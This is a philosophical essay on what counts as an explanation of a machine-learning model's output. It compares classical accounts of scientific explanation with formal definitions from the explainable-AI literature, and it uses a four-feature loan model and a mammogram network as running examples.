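Salmon's later *causal-mechanical* account, from 1984, explains an event by tracing the continuous physical processes and interactions that led to it. The flagpole blocks light on its way to the ground, so the pole can explain the shadow but not the reverse. However, tracing processes doesn't show which features matter. The bank's computer may load all four features into memory, so a full physical record of A's application would include home ownership.

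The *new mechanists*, who mostly write about the life sciences, hold that to explain something is to show how organised parts work together to produce it. A drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how. To explain a nerve impulse, a biologist describes the cell membrane, the channels in it, and the order in which they open and close. Research on circuits in neural networks has much in common with this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, new mechanists and their critics disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver considers a famous model of the nerve impulse deficient because it doesn't specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close the channels, while others hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Explanations of machine-learning models involve the same conflict between completeness and compactness.

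James Woodward's 2003 *interventionist* account requires an explanation to include a generalisation about how the outcome depends on other variables. The generalisation must cover what actually happened and at least one change that would have led to a different outcome. The change must be an *intervention*, which changes one variable without separately changing anything else that affects the outcome. Changing home ownership never changes the loan decision, so it doesn't help explain the decision. Giving a refused applicant a guarantor does change the decision, so the guarantor can help explain it. The decision can't explain the guarantor, because overriding the decision doesn't give the applicant one.

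On Woodward's account, A's guarantor doesn't by itself explain A's approval. The guarantor is a sufficient reason for the approval, but removing it alone doesn't change the decision. The explanation needs a generalisation that involves more than the guarantor, such as the full formula.

| Account | What an explanation must do | Excludes home ownership? | Excludes explaining the missing guarantor by the refusal? |
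|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Deduce the event from laws and facts | No | No |
| Inductive-statistical | Make the event highly probable | No | No |
| Statistical relevance | Cite what changes its probability | Yes | No |
| Causal-mechanical | Trace the physical processes behind it | No | Yes |
| New mechanist | Show how organised parts produce it | Yes, if only parts that contribute count | Yes |
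| Interventionist | Show what would have changed it | Yes | Yes |

### Listing every weight

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the deductive, inductive-statistical, causal-mechanical and new mechanist accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to anything else in science. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with experts 90% of the time.

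A ResNet-18 is a neural network with about 11 million weights that can be used to classify images. A deductive explanation of one classification would list all the weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. A causal-mechanical explanation would describe the signals between units as causal interactions. A new mechanist explanation would treat the units and layers as parts and signalling as their activity.

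Erasmus and colleagues conclude that adding complexity never makes something less explainable, which they call the *indefeasibility thesis*. If a conclusion follows from a law, it also follows from any longer list of laws that entails that law. For example, a bank could replace the loan model's formula with all 16 rows of its table, and A's approval would still follow. Likewise, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

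On this view, accuracy competes with understanding, not with explainability, because explanations of complex networks exist but are hard to follow. Researchers should therefore *interpret* these explanations, which means turning them into others that are easier to understand. Examples include reducing the loan table to the formula and approximating a network with a small decision tree.

The argument about longer lists is valid, but it inherits the weaknesses of the deductive model. Erasmus and colleagues respond to the hexed salt example by saying that adding irrelevant claims to an explanation makes it worse, but it remains an explanation. They also reject an explanation based on the claim that *only* hexed salt dissolves, because that claim is false. Neither reply deals with the original counterexample, whose only law, that all hexed salt dissolves, is true.

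They add that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in the way that the spell is. Some of it can still be irrelevant to a single output. In many networks, a unit outputs zero if its total input is negative, and the weights on its outgoing connections then make no difference to the network's output. A full list of weights still includes them, just as a full list of A's features includes home ownership.

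### Whether weights are laws, known facts or causes

Páez replies that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, the thesis is trivial, because every output has an explanation even if nobody knows it. If an explanation is a true text that someone can offer, Páez argues, the thesis is false, because people cannot always provide one for a deep network. Erasmus and colleagues mean texts, so the dispute is about whether a suitable text is available.

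Páez objects to the deductive explanation on the grounds that weights are not laws, which is correct by Hempel's standard. Hempel ruled out any "law" that is equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and a description of a trained network is such a list (one connection has a weight of 0.3, another −1.2, and so on). One could count the weights as particular facts and add a general premise, such as "any network with these weights gives this output for this image", but that premise is a truth of arithmetic, not a law of nature.

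The deductive model therefore doesn't apply to networks without modification. This result is of limited importance, since Páez notes that philosophers now consider Hempel's models "museum pieces". Woodward's account requires only a generalisation that remains correct under some changes, not a law of Hempel's kind.

Páez also doubts that deterministic rules can connect inputs to outputs, because no class of inputs leads to the correct decision every time. But explaining an output doesn't require showing that it is correct, and every proven sufficient reason is a deterministic rule.

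His case against the inductive-statistical explanation is stronger. Hempel wanted the account to explain single events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the network's accuracy, by citing its training procedure and data. They don't show how details of training could serve as statistical laws. And a patient who knows that the network is usually right still doesn't know how it classified her mammogram.

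An explanation must also be true, and Páez argues that nobody can verify which parameters a network uses. His argument relies on *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often aren't, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs.

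Identifiability, however, concerns what someone can work out from data. Someone with access to an existing network can read its weights directly, whether or not they are identifiable. No one can tell from loan decisions alone which of several equivalent formulas a bank's program uses, but the bank's programmers can open the file and look. Likewise, whoever runs the mammogram network can copy its weights from the disk.

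The objection does apply to outsiders. A refused applicant who receives a list of weights usually can't check it and has to trust the bank. Räz distinguishes people who can only send inputs to a model and observe the outputs from people who can also see its parameters or know how it was trained. But factivity requires only that an explanation be true, so an explanation can satisfy it even if outsiders can't verify it.

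Páez objects to causal-mechanical and new mechanist explanations on the grounds that a neural network is a mathematical function, so its "signals" are causes only by analogy. The computer's circuits contain real causes, but he sees no way to match them with the network's operations, and each run may use different physical components.

Matching a model's numbers to physical states of the computer is not hopeless, since a debugger shows programmers which place in memory holds which number during a run. Researchers also change those numbers when they replace the activity of units in circuit experiments. This is a physical intervention with a physical effect, and they can do it without tracing an electrical signal.

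These experiments fit Woodward's account much better than Salmon's, and Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues didn't use it. They set it aside because it favours explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", and they don't think such preferences should affect whether something is explainable.

### Explanation without causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives a better defence of the view that models have no causes inside them. A program is an abstract specification that many computers can carry out, and causes belong only to particular runs of it. Suppose a loan model approves applicant A, but a computer with a faulty chip runs the model and refuses A. That computer has made a mistake, and the model still approves A.

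Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of Woodward's account, because a model's outputs still depend on its inputs and internal values. Woodward lists four conditions for an intervention, and Buijsman argues that models can meet all of them once the word "cause" is removed. Suppose a researcher overwrites the intermediate result "*I* and *D*" with "false" while the program is processing the application of C, who has steady income and low debt but no guarantor:

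1. The researcher's action changes the intermediate result.
2. That result no longer depends on C's income and debt.
3. The action affects the decision only through that result.
4. The action is independent of whatever else affects the decision, which here is the guarantor.

The decision changes from approval to refusal, so it depends on the intermediate result.

Without causes, the problem of direction returns, because mathematical relations can hold both ways. Some philosophers reply that an output doesn't determine a particular input, since many different inputs lead to refusal. Marc Lange objects that this difference can disappear once we fill in enough detail. For example, suppose a model refuses an applicant who has no steady income, high debt and no guarantor, and the smallest change that leads to approval is adding a guarantor. Then the model would have approved the application if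 there had been a guarantor, and there would have been a guarantor if the model had approved it. Counterfactual explainers search for this kind of smallest change.

Buijsman solves this by using the order in which a program runs to give the explanation a direction, from input to output. Any computer that runs the loan model has to read the application before it can produce the decision, and overwriting the decision afterwards doesn't change the application.

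The solution doesn't work for facts that follow from a theorem. Suppose more women than men carry a disease. Apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, no test that estimates people's risk can satisfy all three common definitions of fairness between the two groups. This theorem explains why every such test fails at least one of the definitions, but the explanation doesn't refer to the steps of any program. The same is true when the explanation is that every surrogate with only two features gets at least two of the loan model's outputs wrong. Buijsman accepts that such explanations must get their direction from somewhere else and doubts that a single account covers both kinds of explanation.

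### How deep an explanation goes

Buijsman used Woodward's account to define explanation for machine learning. On this definition, an explanation must contain a generalisation that covers the actual case and at least one case with a different output. Decision trees usually qualify, but feature attributions don't, because they give no output for any other case. A single counterfactual, such as "with a guarantor you would have been approved", doesn't qualify either, though it may suggest a suitable generalisation to the reader. The definition therefore excludes much of what the field calls explanation.

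An explanation is *deeper* if it correctly answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. Depth therefore depends on how accurate the explanation's generalisation is and how many cases it covers, and both depend on the choice of variables. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card is red" is a deeper explanation than "because the card is scarlet", since it also gives the right answer for a crimson card. But the variables can become too abstract. "Because the card is red, or is food, or tickles the pigeon's chin" covers more cases, but food and tickling have nothing to do with this one.

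A generalisation can cover several models. One image classifier learned to recognise a fish called the tench by the fingers of the people holding it in the training photographs. Models pick up irrelevant features that occur with the right label in their training data, and this generalisation explains both this error and many errors by other models.

The more readable explanation isn't always the deeper one. The rule "approve with a guarantor, refuse with neither a guarantor nor steady income" covers 12 of the loan model's 16 inputs. The formula covers all 16, so it is deeper. But an eight-row table of income, debt and guarantor answers the same questions as the formula, with the same variables and the same accuracy, so it is just as deep. A full list of a network's weights also rates well on depth, because it determines the output for every possible image. Its main faults by this standard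 are that it is stated in terms of single pixels and applies to only one network.

### Whether a list of weights is an explanation

Páez's objections show that the list of weights does not meet Hempel's conditions, but not that it is false or unavailable. The list is sound if the numbers are copied correctly. It is also complete in two senses, since it includes every part of the network and applies to every input. But it is neither compact nor comprehensible, so whether it is an explanation depends on whether every explanation must be compact and comprehensible, or only a good one.

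According to Mattioli and colleagues, Hempel thought terms like "comprehensible" did not apply to scientific explanation, which he compared to mathematical proof. A proof that relies on a computer for some of its steps may be too long for anyone to hold in mind, but it is still a proof. Erasmus and colleagues likewise hold that whether an account is an explanation shouldn't depend on who can understand it. They point out that an engineer may understand an account that a radiologist can't follow.

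Other accounts do include something like the missing criteria. Philip Kitcher's *unificationist* account defines explanations as arguments that belong to the most economical way of deriving many facts from a few patterns, so a kind of compactness is part of the definition. Erasmus and Brunet report that Yunus Prasetya used this account to argue that the indefeasibility thesis is false. Bas van Fraassen's *pragmatic* account treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and what counts as relevant depends on the asker's knowledge and interests. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* calls a system explainable when it comes with an explanation that lets the people concerned understand why it made a decision. Räz accepts some dependence on the audience but warns that too much would make explanation purely subjective.

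Suppose a patient asks why the network classified her breast tissue as dense, and the hospital sends her 11 million numbers. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she has received an explanation that still needs interpreting, but if the definition requires comprehensibility, she hasn't received one. Both sides could agree that the hospital should send her something she can understand, and so could Páez, who prefers to talk about understanding rather than explanation. But if a law or contract entitled her to "an explanation" without mentioning its quality, the definition would determine whether the hospital had already met its obligation.

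## Formal definitions made for machine learning

A hospital can check whether it has given a patient an explanation only if the definition of "explanation" sets testable conditions. Computer scientists have written several definitions meant to do this, and the loan model is small enough that a reader can check by hand whether each one is too broad or too narrow.

### Causes the listener does not know about

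In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not know for certain and that, if true, would be a cause of the outcome. They intended the definition for any AI system that has to explain its findings, not for machine learning in particular.

Their definition of a cause uses variables and equations. For the loan model, the variables are the four features and the decision, and the equation is the formula. A fact is a cause of an outcome if changing the fact would change the outcome. The definition allows some other variables to be changed first, as long as the original fact still produces the outcome whichever of those changes are made. Applicant A has all four features, so removing the guarantor alone doesn't change the decision. But if A's income were not steady, the decision would depend on the guarantor, so the guarantor is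 a cause of A's approval. Home ownership isn't a cause, because no setting of the other features makes the decision depend on it.

A set of facts then explains an outcome to a listener under four conditions:

- The outcome occurs in every situation that the listener considers possible.
- In every such situation where the facts hold, they include a cause of the outcome and are enough to produce it in the sense above.
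- No smaller set of these facts meets the previous condition.
- The listener considers it possible that the facts hold, and also possible that they don't.

Suppose a bank employee knows the formula and that the model approved an application, but hasn't seen the application, which leaves ten possible inputs. "The applicant has a guarantor" meets all four conditions, and so does "the applicant has steady income and low debt". "Steady income" alone fails, because an applicant with steady income, high debt and a guarantor is approved only because of the guarantor. So far the definition gives the same two reasons as the abductive explanations of A's approval.

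The definition also accepts "the applicant has steady income and no guarantor". The employee knows the loan was approved, so such an applicant must have low debt, and steady income helped cause the approval. Neither fact meets the conditions by itself, so the set counts as minimal. Yet lacking a guarantor never helps anyone get a loan. The definition is slightly too wide because it can include a fact that narrows down the possible situations but did not contribute to the outcome.

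The basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. For applicant B, who has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income, "steady income and low debt" would still qualify as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl point out that a truth requirement is easy to add.

The definition's dependence on the listener's knowledge causes more trouble. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. His job explains the cancer to someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows about his job needs to be told of the link. They therefore give a more general definition, in which an explanation pairs a statement about the equations with a set of facts, but it still requires the listener to be unsure of the facts. A refused applicant usually knows all the facts in the application and lacks only the formula.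 If the four features are the only variables, nothing the bank could tell this applicant would count as an explanation, so the definition excludes one of the most common reasons people ask for one.

Facts that only sometimes cause the outcome can be *partial* explanations. Six of the ten approved inputs include steady income, and steady income is a cause of the approval in four of those six. If the ten inputs are equally likely, steady income is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 2/3. The precision of the rule "steady income, so approve" is higher, at 75%, because precision also counts approvals that steady income did not cause.

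People can also create an explanation just by adding a variable. In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a television sometimes shows no picture for reasons nobody understands, and in some cases their definition yields no explanation. If a variable is added for the mysterious fault, that variable becomes the explanation. Halpern and Pearl observe that people have used gods and the names of medical syndromes in this way. A researcher could do the same by naming an unexplained unit in a network "the risk unit".

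### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, regard necessity and sufficiency as the building blocks of every successful explanation, and measure both by degrees. They call any yes/no property of a case a *factor*. For a factor *c* and an output *y*:

sufficiency = P(the output is *y* | *c* holds)

necessity = P(*c* holds | the output is *y*)

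A rule's sufficiency is its precision, and its necessity is the share of approvals that it covers. The rule "has a guarantor" has a sufficiency of 100% and a necessity of 80%. SHAP's payoff function also measures sufficiency. The payoff for steady income, 3/4, is its sufficiency for approval.

Watson and colleagues add a procedure for choosing between factors. The user supplies the model, a probability distribution over cases, a list of possible factors and an order of preference, for instance shorter factors before longer ones. The user also sets a threshold for sufficiency. Their algorithm, LENS, then works as follows:

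1. It draws cases from the distribution and runs the model on them.
2. It goes through the factors in order of preference, skipping any factor for which it has already accepted a preferred alternative.
3. It estimates the sufficiency of each remaining factor and accepts those that reach the threshold.
4. It reports the share of cases with this output that the accepted factors cover together.

If the algorithm has the exact probabilities, it finds every factor that reaches the threshold without a preferred alternative, and no others. Suppose all 16 loan applications are equally likely and the list contains only the four single features:

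| Threshold | Accepted factors | Share of approvals covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Guarantor | 80% |
| 75% | Guarantor, steady income, low debt | 100% |
| 60% | All four | 100% |

A lower threshold covers more approvals but admits weaker factors. At 60%, even home ownership qualifies, with a sufficiency of 62.5%, because the definition doesn't require a factor to affect the output.

A higher threshold doesn't always help. If every homeowner in the bank's records has a guarantor, and the user draws cases from those records, home ownership has a sufficiency of 100%. Varying each feature independently lowers it back to 62.5%. Watson and colleagues deliberately allow both choices because they want one framework for logical, probabilistic and causal readings of the two terms. They reject the view that non-causal readings are a mistake. The user's choice of distribution therefore determines whether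 a mere correlate can count as an explanation.

The list of factors matters just as much. For example, "meets the model's conditions for approval" is a yes/no property of an application that scores 100% on both measures, but an applicant learns nothing from it, so the user has to keep it off the list. The definition excludes circuits because a circuit is not a property of an application.

### Axioms that cannot hold together

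Instead of defining one explanation at a time, one can list properties that an explainer should have and work out which explainers have them. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, do this for explainers that check their explanations against a dataset because they can't search every possible input. They state ten axioms. Six of them are enough to show where the conflicts come from:

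- *Feasibility:* an explanation consists of feature values that the case actually has.
- *Validity:* no record in the dataset has those values and a different output.
- *Success:* every record gets at least one explanation.
- *Coherence:* if two records have different outputs, no possible input fits an explanation of each.
- *Irreducibility:* dropping any value from an explanation would let in a record with a different output.
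- *Completeness:* the explainer leaves out no valid explanation.

No explainer can satisfy feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility together. Four of the loan model's decisions, all about tenants, are enough to prove it:

| Applicant | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Approve |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Approve |
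| 4 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |

Applicants 1 and 2 differ only in the guarantor, so any valid explanation of applicant 1's approval must mention it. Neither refused applicant has a guarantor, so that one value is enough, and irreducibility forbids adding anything. In the same way, the comparison with applicant 3 leaves "no steady income" as the only explanation of applicant 4's refusal. But applicant B has a guarantor and no steady income. One explanation implies that the model would approve B and the other implies that it would refuse. (The proof doesn't need validity as a separate assumption, because it follows from feasibility, success and coherence.)

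An explainer can avoid this problem by giving up one of the properties. Amgoud and colleagues describe an "irrefutable" explainer that keeps only the explanations that conflict with no others. They tried it on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. "Gives milk" separates the antelope from every non-mammal in the data, and "has feathers" separates the crow from every non-bird, but these explanations conflict because an imaginary animal could have both features. The irrefutable explanation of why the antelope is a mammal avoids such conflicts by listing 14 of the 16 features.

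An even simpler explainer returns the whole record as its own explanation. Amgoud and colleagues call this explainer trivial and useless, yet it satisfies six of the ten axioms. An explainer that finds abductive explanations by searching the whole input space satisfies only one more. Counting satisfied axioms is therefore a poor way to judge an explainer, and the axioms are too broad as a definition unless they include irreducibility or something like it.

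Some sets of axioms characterise explainers exactly. An explainer satisfies feasibility and validity if and only if each explanation it returns is a set of the case's own values such that every case in the dataset sharing those values gets the same output. The only explainer that also satisfies completeness is the one that returns all such sets.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* applies the same method to explanations of how an output could have been different. It states nine axioms, finds seven combinations that no explainer can satisfy, and matches five other combinations with five families of explainers. The families give different answers about the same person. Take a tenant with steady income, high debt and no guarantor, whom the model refuses:

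| Type of reason | What it guarantees | Smallest reasons for this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Any applicant without these values gets a different decision | No guarantor |
| Local necessary | Changing exactly these values changes this applicant's decision, whatever the new values are | No guarantor; high debt |
| Global sufficient | Anyone with these values gets a different decision | Guarantor; steady income and low debt |
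| "Sceptical" sufficient | The same, using only values this applicant lacks | Guarantor |
| "Credulous" sufficient | Giving this applicant these new values changes the decision | Guarantor; low debt |

"Low debt" is a credulous reason but not a sceptical one, because low debt would not help an applicant who also lacked steady income. Nearly all the published explainers the paper classifies produce credulous reasons. Only the global sufficient and credulous types always exist. For example, Applicant C, who has steady income, low debt and no guarantor, has no sceptical reason, because every combination of values that guarantees a refusal includes "no guarantor", which is already true of C.

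The theorems don't show which of the five types is the real meaning of "counterfactual explanation". For each of the other compatible combinations of axioms, the paper proves that at least one explainer satisfies it but doesn't describe all the explainers that do. Both papers assume that an explanation is a set of feature values. This excludes attribution scores, prototypes and circuits, so the axioms can't define explanation in general.

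### Four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, define interpretable models instead of explanations. A symmetry is a property that stays the same under some transformation, as a circle looks the same after a rotation. They hypothesise that four symmetries are enough to say when a model is interpretable to a given user:

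- *Inference equivariance.* The user can predict the model's output. Translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict must give the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
- *Information invariance.* A much smaller description *Z* can replace the input *X* without losing anything relevant to the output. In the loan model, dropping home ownership loses nothing and halves the number of cases to check, from 16 to 8.
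- *Concept-closure invariance.* The model's concepts apply to the same things as the user's. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the concept, but translating it as "un" doesn't. The loan model would fail for an applicant who counts regular freelance work as steady income if the bank doesn't.
- *Structural invariance.* The model has a form that the user can reason with. Someone who can only add up points can still follow the loan model: one point each for steady income and low debt, two for a guarantor, and approval at two points. Nobody can write "exactly one of two documents" as a points system of this kind.

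Each of the last three symmetries addresses a difficulty with the first. Checking whether a user can predict every output is infeasible for large inputs, since even at 10 by 10 pixels there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images. A smaller description makes the check feasible, shared concepts make the translation reliable, and a familiar form lets the user work out the output.

Barbiero and colleagues also trace several familiar criteria to information invariance. Sparsity means that the model uses few features or parameters, compactness that it excludes irrelevant information, and completeness that the explanation retains everything needed to predict the output. They describe these properties as mechanisms that make information invariance possible, but they do not prove that a model with this symmetry must have them. Their conclusion calls for a systematic formal validation of such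 links.

Information invariance has a weakness similar to the one in Watson and colleagues' list of factors. Nothing prevents *Z* from being the decision itself. The concept "meets the bank's standard" takes less than one bit to record and retains everything relevant to the output. If the user understands the phrase to mean whatever the bank approves, the concept also matches the user's understanding, and the remaining model, "approve anyone who meets the standard", is very simple. But a neural network that nobody understands could calculate whether an applicant meets the standard. A user who can predict perfectly from *Z* may then have no idea what the model will do with an application, although Barbiero and colleagues hold that checking predictions from *Z* is equivalent to checking them from *X*. Requiring the user to predict from the application itself would exclude this case but would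 bring back the enormous check.

The definition also excludes much of what the field accepts. According to Barbiero and colleagues, feature attributions violate information invariance because they use the original inputs, and decision trees that split on single pixels violate concept closure. Concept-based models fail the structural requirement if a neural network makes the final prediction from the concepts.

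They answer three objections. The first is that no universal definition is possible because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of the four symmetries explicitly refer to the user, so the definition can be universal even though its results vary. That reply works, as it did for comprehensibility. The second is that four symmetries may not be enough, particularly since researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. They reply that others can extend the framework if new properties turn up, which makes it flexible but also makes it harder to refute the hypothesis that these four suffice. The third is that the category theory it uses will put many researchers off. They reply that simple examples can convey each idea.

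The number of symmetries soon changed. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time:

1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
2. The concepts alone determine the output.
3. The model combines the concepts in ways the user can manage.

Each premise leads to one symmetry, so there are now three. The symmetry for concepts requires only that the model's scores change in the same direction as the user's judgments. If a change to an apple makes it seem larger to the user, the model's score for "size" must also rise, by any amount. The symmetries yield constraints that a designer can add to a model's training or build into its architecture. Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built this way perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude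 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models.

They also say that other premises would give different but consistent theories, just as different postulates give different geometries. On that view there can be as many definitions of interpretability as there are sets of premises, and a bank can't use the theory to decide which set to adopt. The result about accuracy holds for interpretability as these three premises define it.

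### A test for whole models

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposes a test that a regulator could use to decide whether a model is inherently explainable. One draws the model as a network of operations and attaches an *annotation* to each part, consisting of a hypothesis about what the part does and evidence for it. Further annotations describe how the parts combine. The model passes if the annotations cover every part and every combination, up to the whole model.

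For the loan model, one annotation could be that a part outputs "yes" exactly when income is steady and debt is low, with the four possible combinations of income and debt as evidence. Another would be that the model approves the loan if either this part's output or the guarantor input is "yes". Home ownership also needs an annotation, to record that it does not affect the decision.

A more realistic example in the paper is PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. Its explanation has 12 annotations for the model's 12 predictors, four for clusters of predictors such as demographics, and one for the total. An AI system drafted the explanation and the researchers checked it by hand.

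The researchers concede that their formal test is too wide. An explanation of a linear model with 10,000 features would pass if it annotated each feature with its weight and added one more annotation stating that all the contributions add up, yet it would explain nothing to most people. To exclude it, they rely on their more general requirement that the audience must understand the explanation and that it must serve its purpose. PREDICT's explanation is for academics who know predictive models, so a patient would need a different one. The evidence also depends on the audience, because a claim counts as verifiable if there is a way of checking it that the audience accepts, and a trusting audience could accept a weak check.

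The researchers call the test sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. Yet one of their formal definitions makes passing the test both necessary and sufficient. They conclude that dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, are not inherently explainable. Their example network has four inputs and 336 connections, which gives about 10¹⁰¹ sets of connections that might form a meaningful part. But a search can be practical even with a large number of candidates, as the deletion algorithm shows for sufficient reasons.

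A network of that size could also learn to reproduce the loan model from its four yes/no features. A single annotation could then cover the whole network, with the formula as the hypothesis and all 16 outputs as the evidence. The test doesn't seem to limit how large a part may be, so this dense network would pass even though nobody would know what any of its units does.

### Matching the steps inside the model

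Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a standard that rules out this kind of success. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for circuits and other structures inside neural networks. They count an explanation as belonging to it if the explanation is:

- *model-level*, so that it concerns the network itself and not a larger system with, say, a search tool attached;
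- *ontic*, so that it refers to things that are really there and not just to a useful rule of thumb;
- *causal-mechanistic*, so that it follows the process step by step without gaps;
- *falsifiable*, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

The goal of such an explanation is *explanatory faithfulness*, the degree to which the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the model's own over a given distribution of inputs. The loan model's two formulas, "(*I* and *D*) or *G*" and "(*I* or *G*) and (*D* or *G*)", are equivalent but imply different intermediate values. For applicant B, a program that follows the first calculates a "no" for "*I* and *D*" and then approves B because of the guarantor. A program that follows the second calculates two intermediate values, both "yes". Each formula is therefore faithful only to the program that follows it.

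An exact copy of the network meets this standard. It matches the intermediate values at every layer, it describes a real causal process, and anyone can test it. The four conditions don't include compression or understanding, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations should compress what they describe in a way that helps people understand it, and note that a zip file compresses data without making it clearer. The conditions therefore allow the mammogram network's 11 million weights to count as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the question of what makes one mechanistic explanation better than another to later work.

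The definition covers only one field's explanations, so excluding counterfactuals and feature attributions does not make it too narrow. It does exclude some work from within that field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is an account of how networks learn that relies on a hypothesised measure of a circuit's efficiency, which they regard as not ontic. They class reading a language model's written reasoning as explaining the whole system, so the definition excludes that too.

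The best explanation depends on the person who wants it. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to make rough adjustments, and a third person might measure precision differently. Even a method that seems to rely only on the data contains assumptions. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into simpler features, assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they add together.

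Faithfulness does not guarantee that people can understand an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that a model relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. The weaker form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand most of what matters in a model's behaviour. They present the principle as a conjecture and do not argue for it. If it is false, some models may have a faithful explanation that no person can understand.

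### What each definition leaves open

These definitions lead to different verdicts on the sentence "the model approved A because A has a guarantor", partly because they define different things and partly because each leaves some choices to whoever applies it. Some choices concern facts a bank could look up, such as which applications it receives. Others, such as a threshold or a set of axioms, depend on what the bank wants the explanation for.

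| Definition | Does "A has a guarantor" qualify? | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl | Yes for an employee who knows the formula but hasn't seen the application; no for A | The variables and equations; what the listener considers possible; probabilities, for partial explanations |
| Watson and colleagues | Yes, if the factors are single features | The distribution of cases; the list of factors; the order of preference; the threshold |
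| Amgoud and colleagues | Yes, under feasibility and validity | The dataset; which of the compatible axioms to adopt |
| *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* | No, because A would get the loan without a guarantor | The features and their possible values; the type of reason; how to rank the reasons |
| Four symmetries, from Barbiero and colleagues | Does not apply, because the definition classifies models | The user's concepts; the translation into them; the forms of model the user can follow |
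| Three symmetries, from Barbiero and colleagues | Does not apply, for the same reason | The user; the premises themselves |
| *Explanation Beyond Intuition* | Not by itself, because the test requires an account of the whole model | The audience; the language; the purpose; what counts as adequate evidence |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No, because it leaves out the steps of the calculation | The distribution of inputs; the level of precision; how to measure precision |

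## The case that no definition will be found, and the replies

Formal definitions differ on whether "A has a guarantor" explains an approval, and Páez doesn't expect further work to settle such disagreements. He is "highly skeptical" that anyone can find a formal definition of explanation that gives necessary and sufficient conditions, though he doesn't prove it impossible. His doubt is about explanation as a whole, so he could accept an exact definition of fidelity or of a sufficient reason.

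Páez sees three options for people who can't apply the philosophers' accounts to neural networks. They could stipulate a definition, which he calls unworkable and arbitrary. They could drop the requirement that explanations be true. Or they could give up the idea that explanation means only one thing in machine learning. He chooses the last and proposes that the methods all provide understanding, so it hardly matters whether anyone calls them explanations.

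### The variety of explanations

Rules, decision trees and prototypes have little in common as objects, and even explanations that look alike can rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, compared four methods that use gradients to produce a heat map of an image. On their reading, the original paper on plain gradients treats the explanation as something that exists in the network and can be found with calculus. The paper on layer-wise relevance propagation defines the explanation as a set of scores that add up to the output, and defends the maps mainly by how they look. Integrated gradients explains an image only by comparing it with a reference image. This classification depends on how one reads the papers, and some labels seem strained (integrated gradients counts as "postmodern"),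 but it does show that two similar heat maps can mean different things.

One reply is that explanations may share a function. A sundial and a quartz watch have no parts in common, but both tell the time. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sorted explanations into 14 types and defined an explanation of any type as something that presents an aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. This definition covers rules, trees and prototypes, but it is too wide, because it also covers "The loan model answers yes or no", which describes the model's behaviour in plain terms but explains nothing. Nauta and colleagues accept that no definition precisely fits every setting.

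Páez's proposal also refers to a function, that of providing understanding of a model. This would give the kind of definition he doubts is possible only if explanations were exactly the things that provide such understanding. Someone may come to understand the loan model by trying out applications on it, without receiving an explanation. And if an explanation can fail, something can be an explanation without providing understanding. The variety of methods therefore rules out a definition by format, and the definitions by function still need refining.

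### The record of philosophy

Páez counts at least a dozen analyses of explanation proposed by philosophers, none of which is generally accepted. He concludes that no amount of conceptual analysis will produce a clear definition of explanation for AI.

The long failure to define explanation is some evidence that no definition will be found, but it isn't conclusive. People followed fixed procedures for calculation for thousands of years before Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined, in 1936, what such procedures can compute. Their definitions looked very different but picked out the same functions, which was a good reason to think both were right. Definitions of explanation, however, have not converged in this way.

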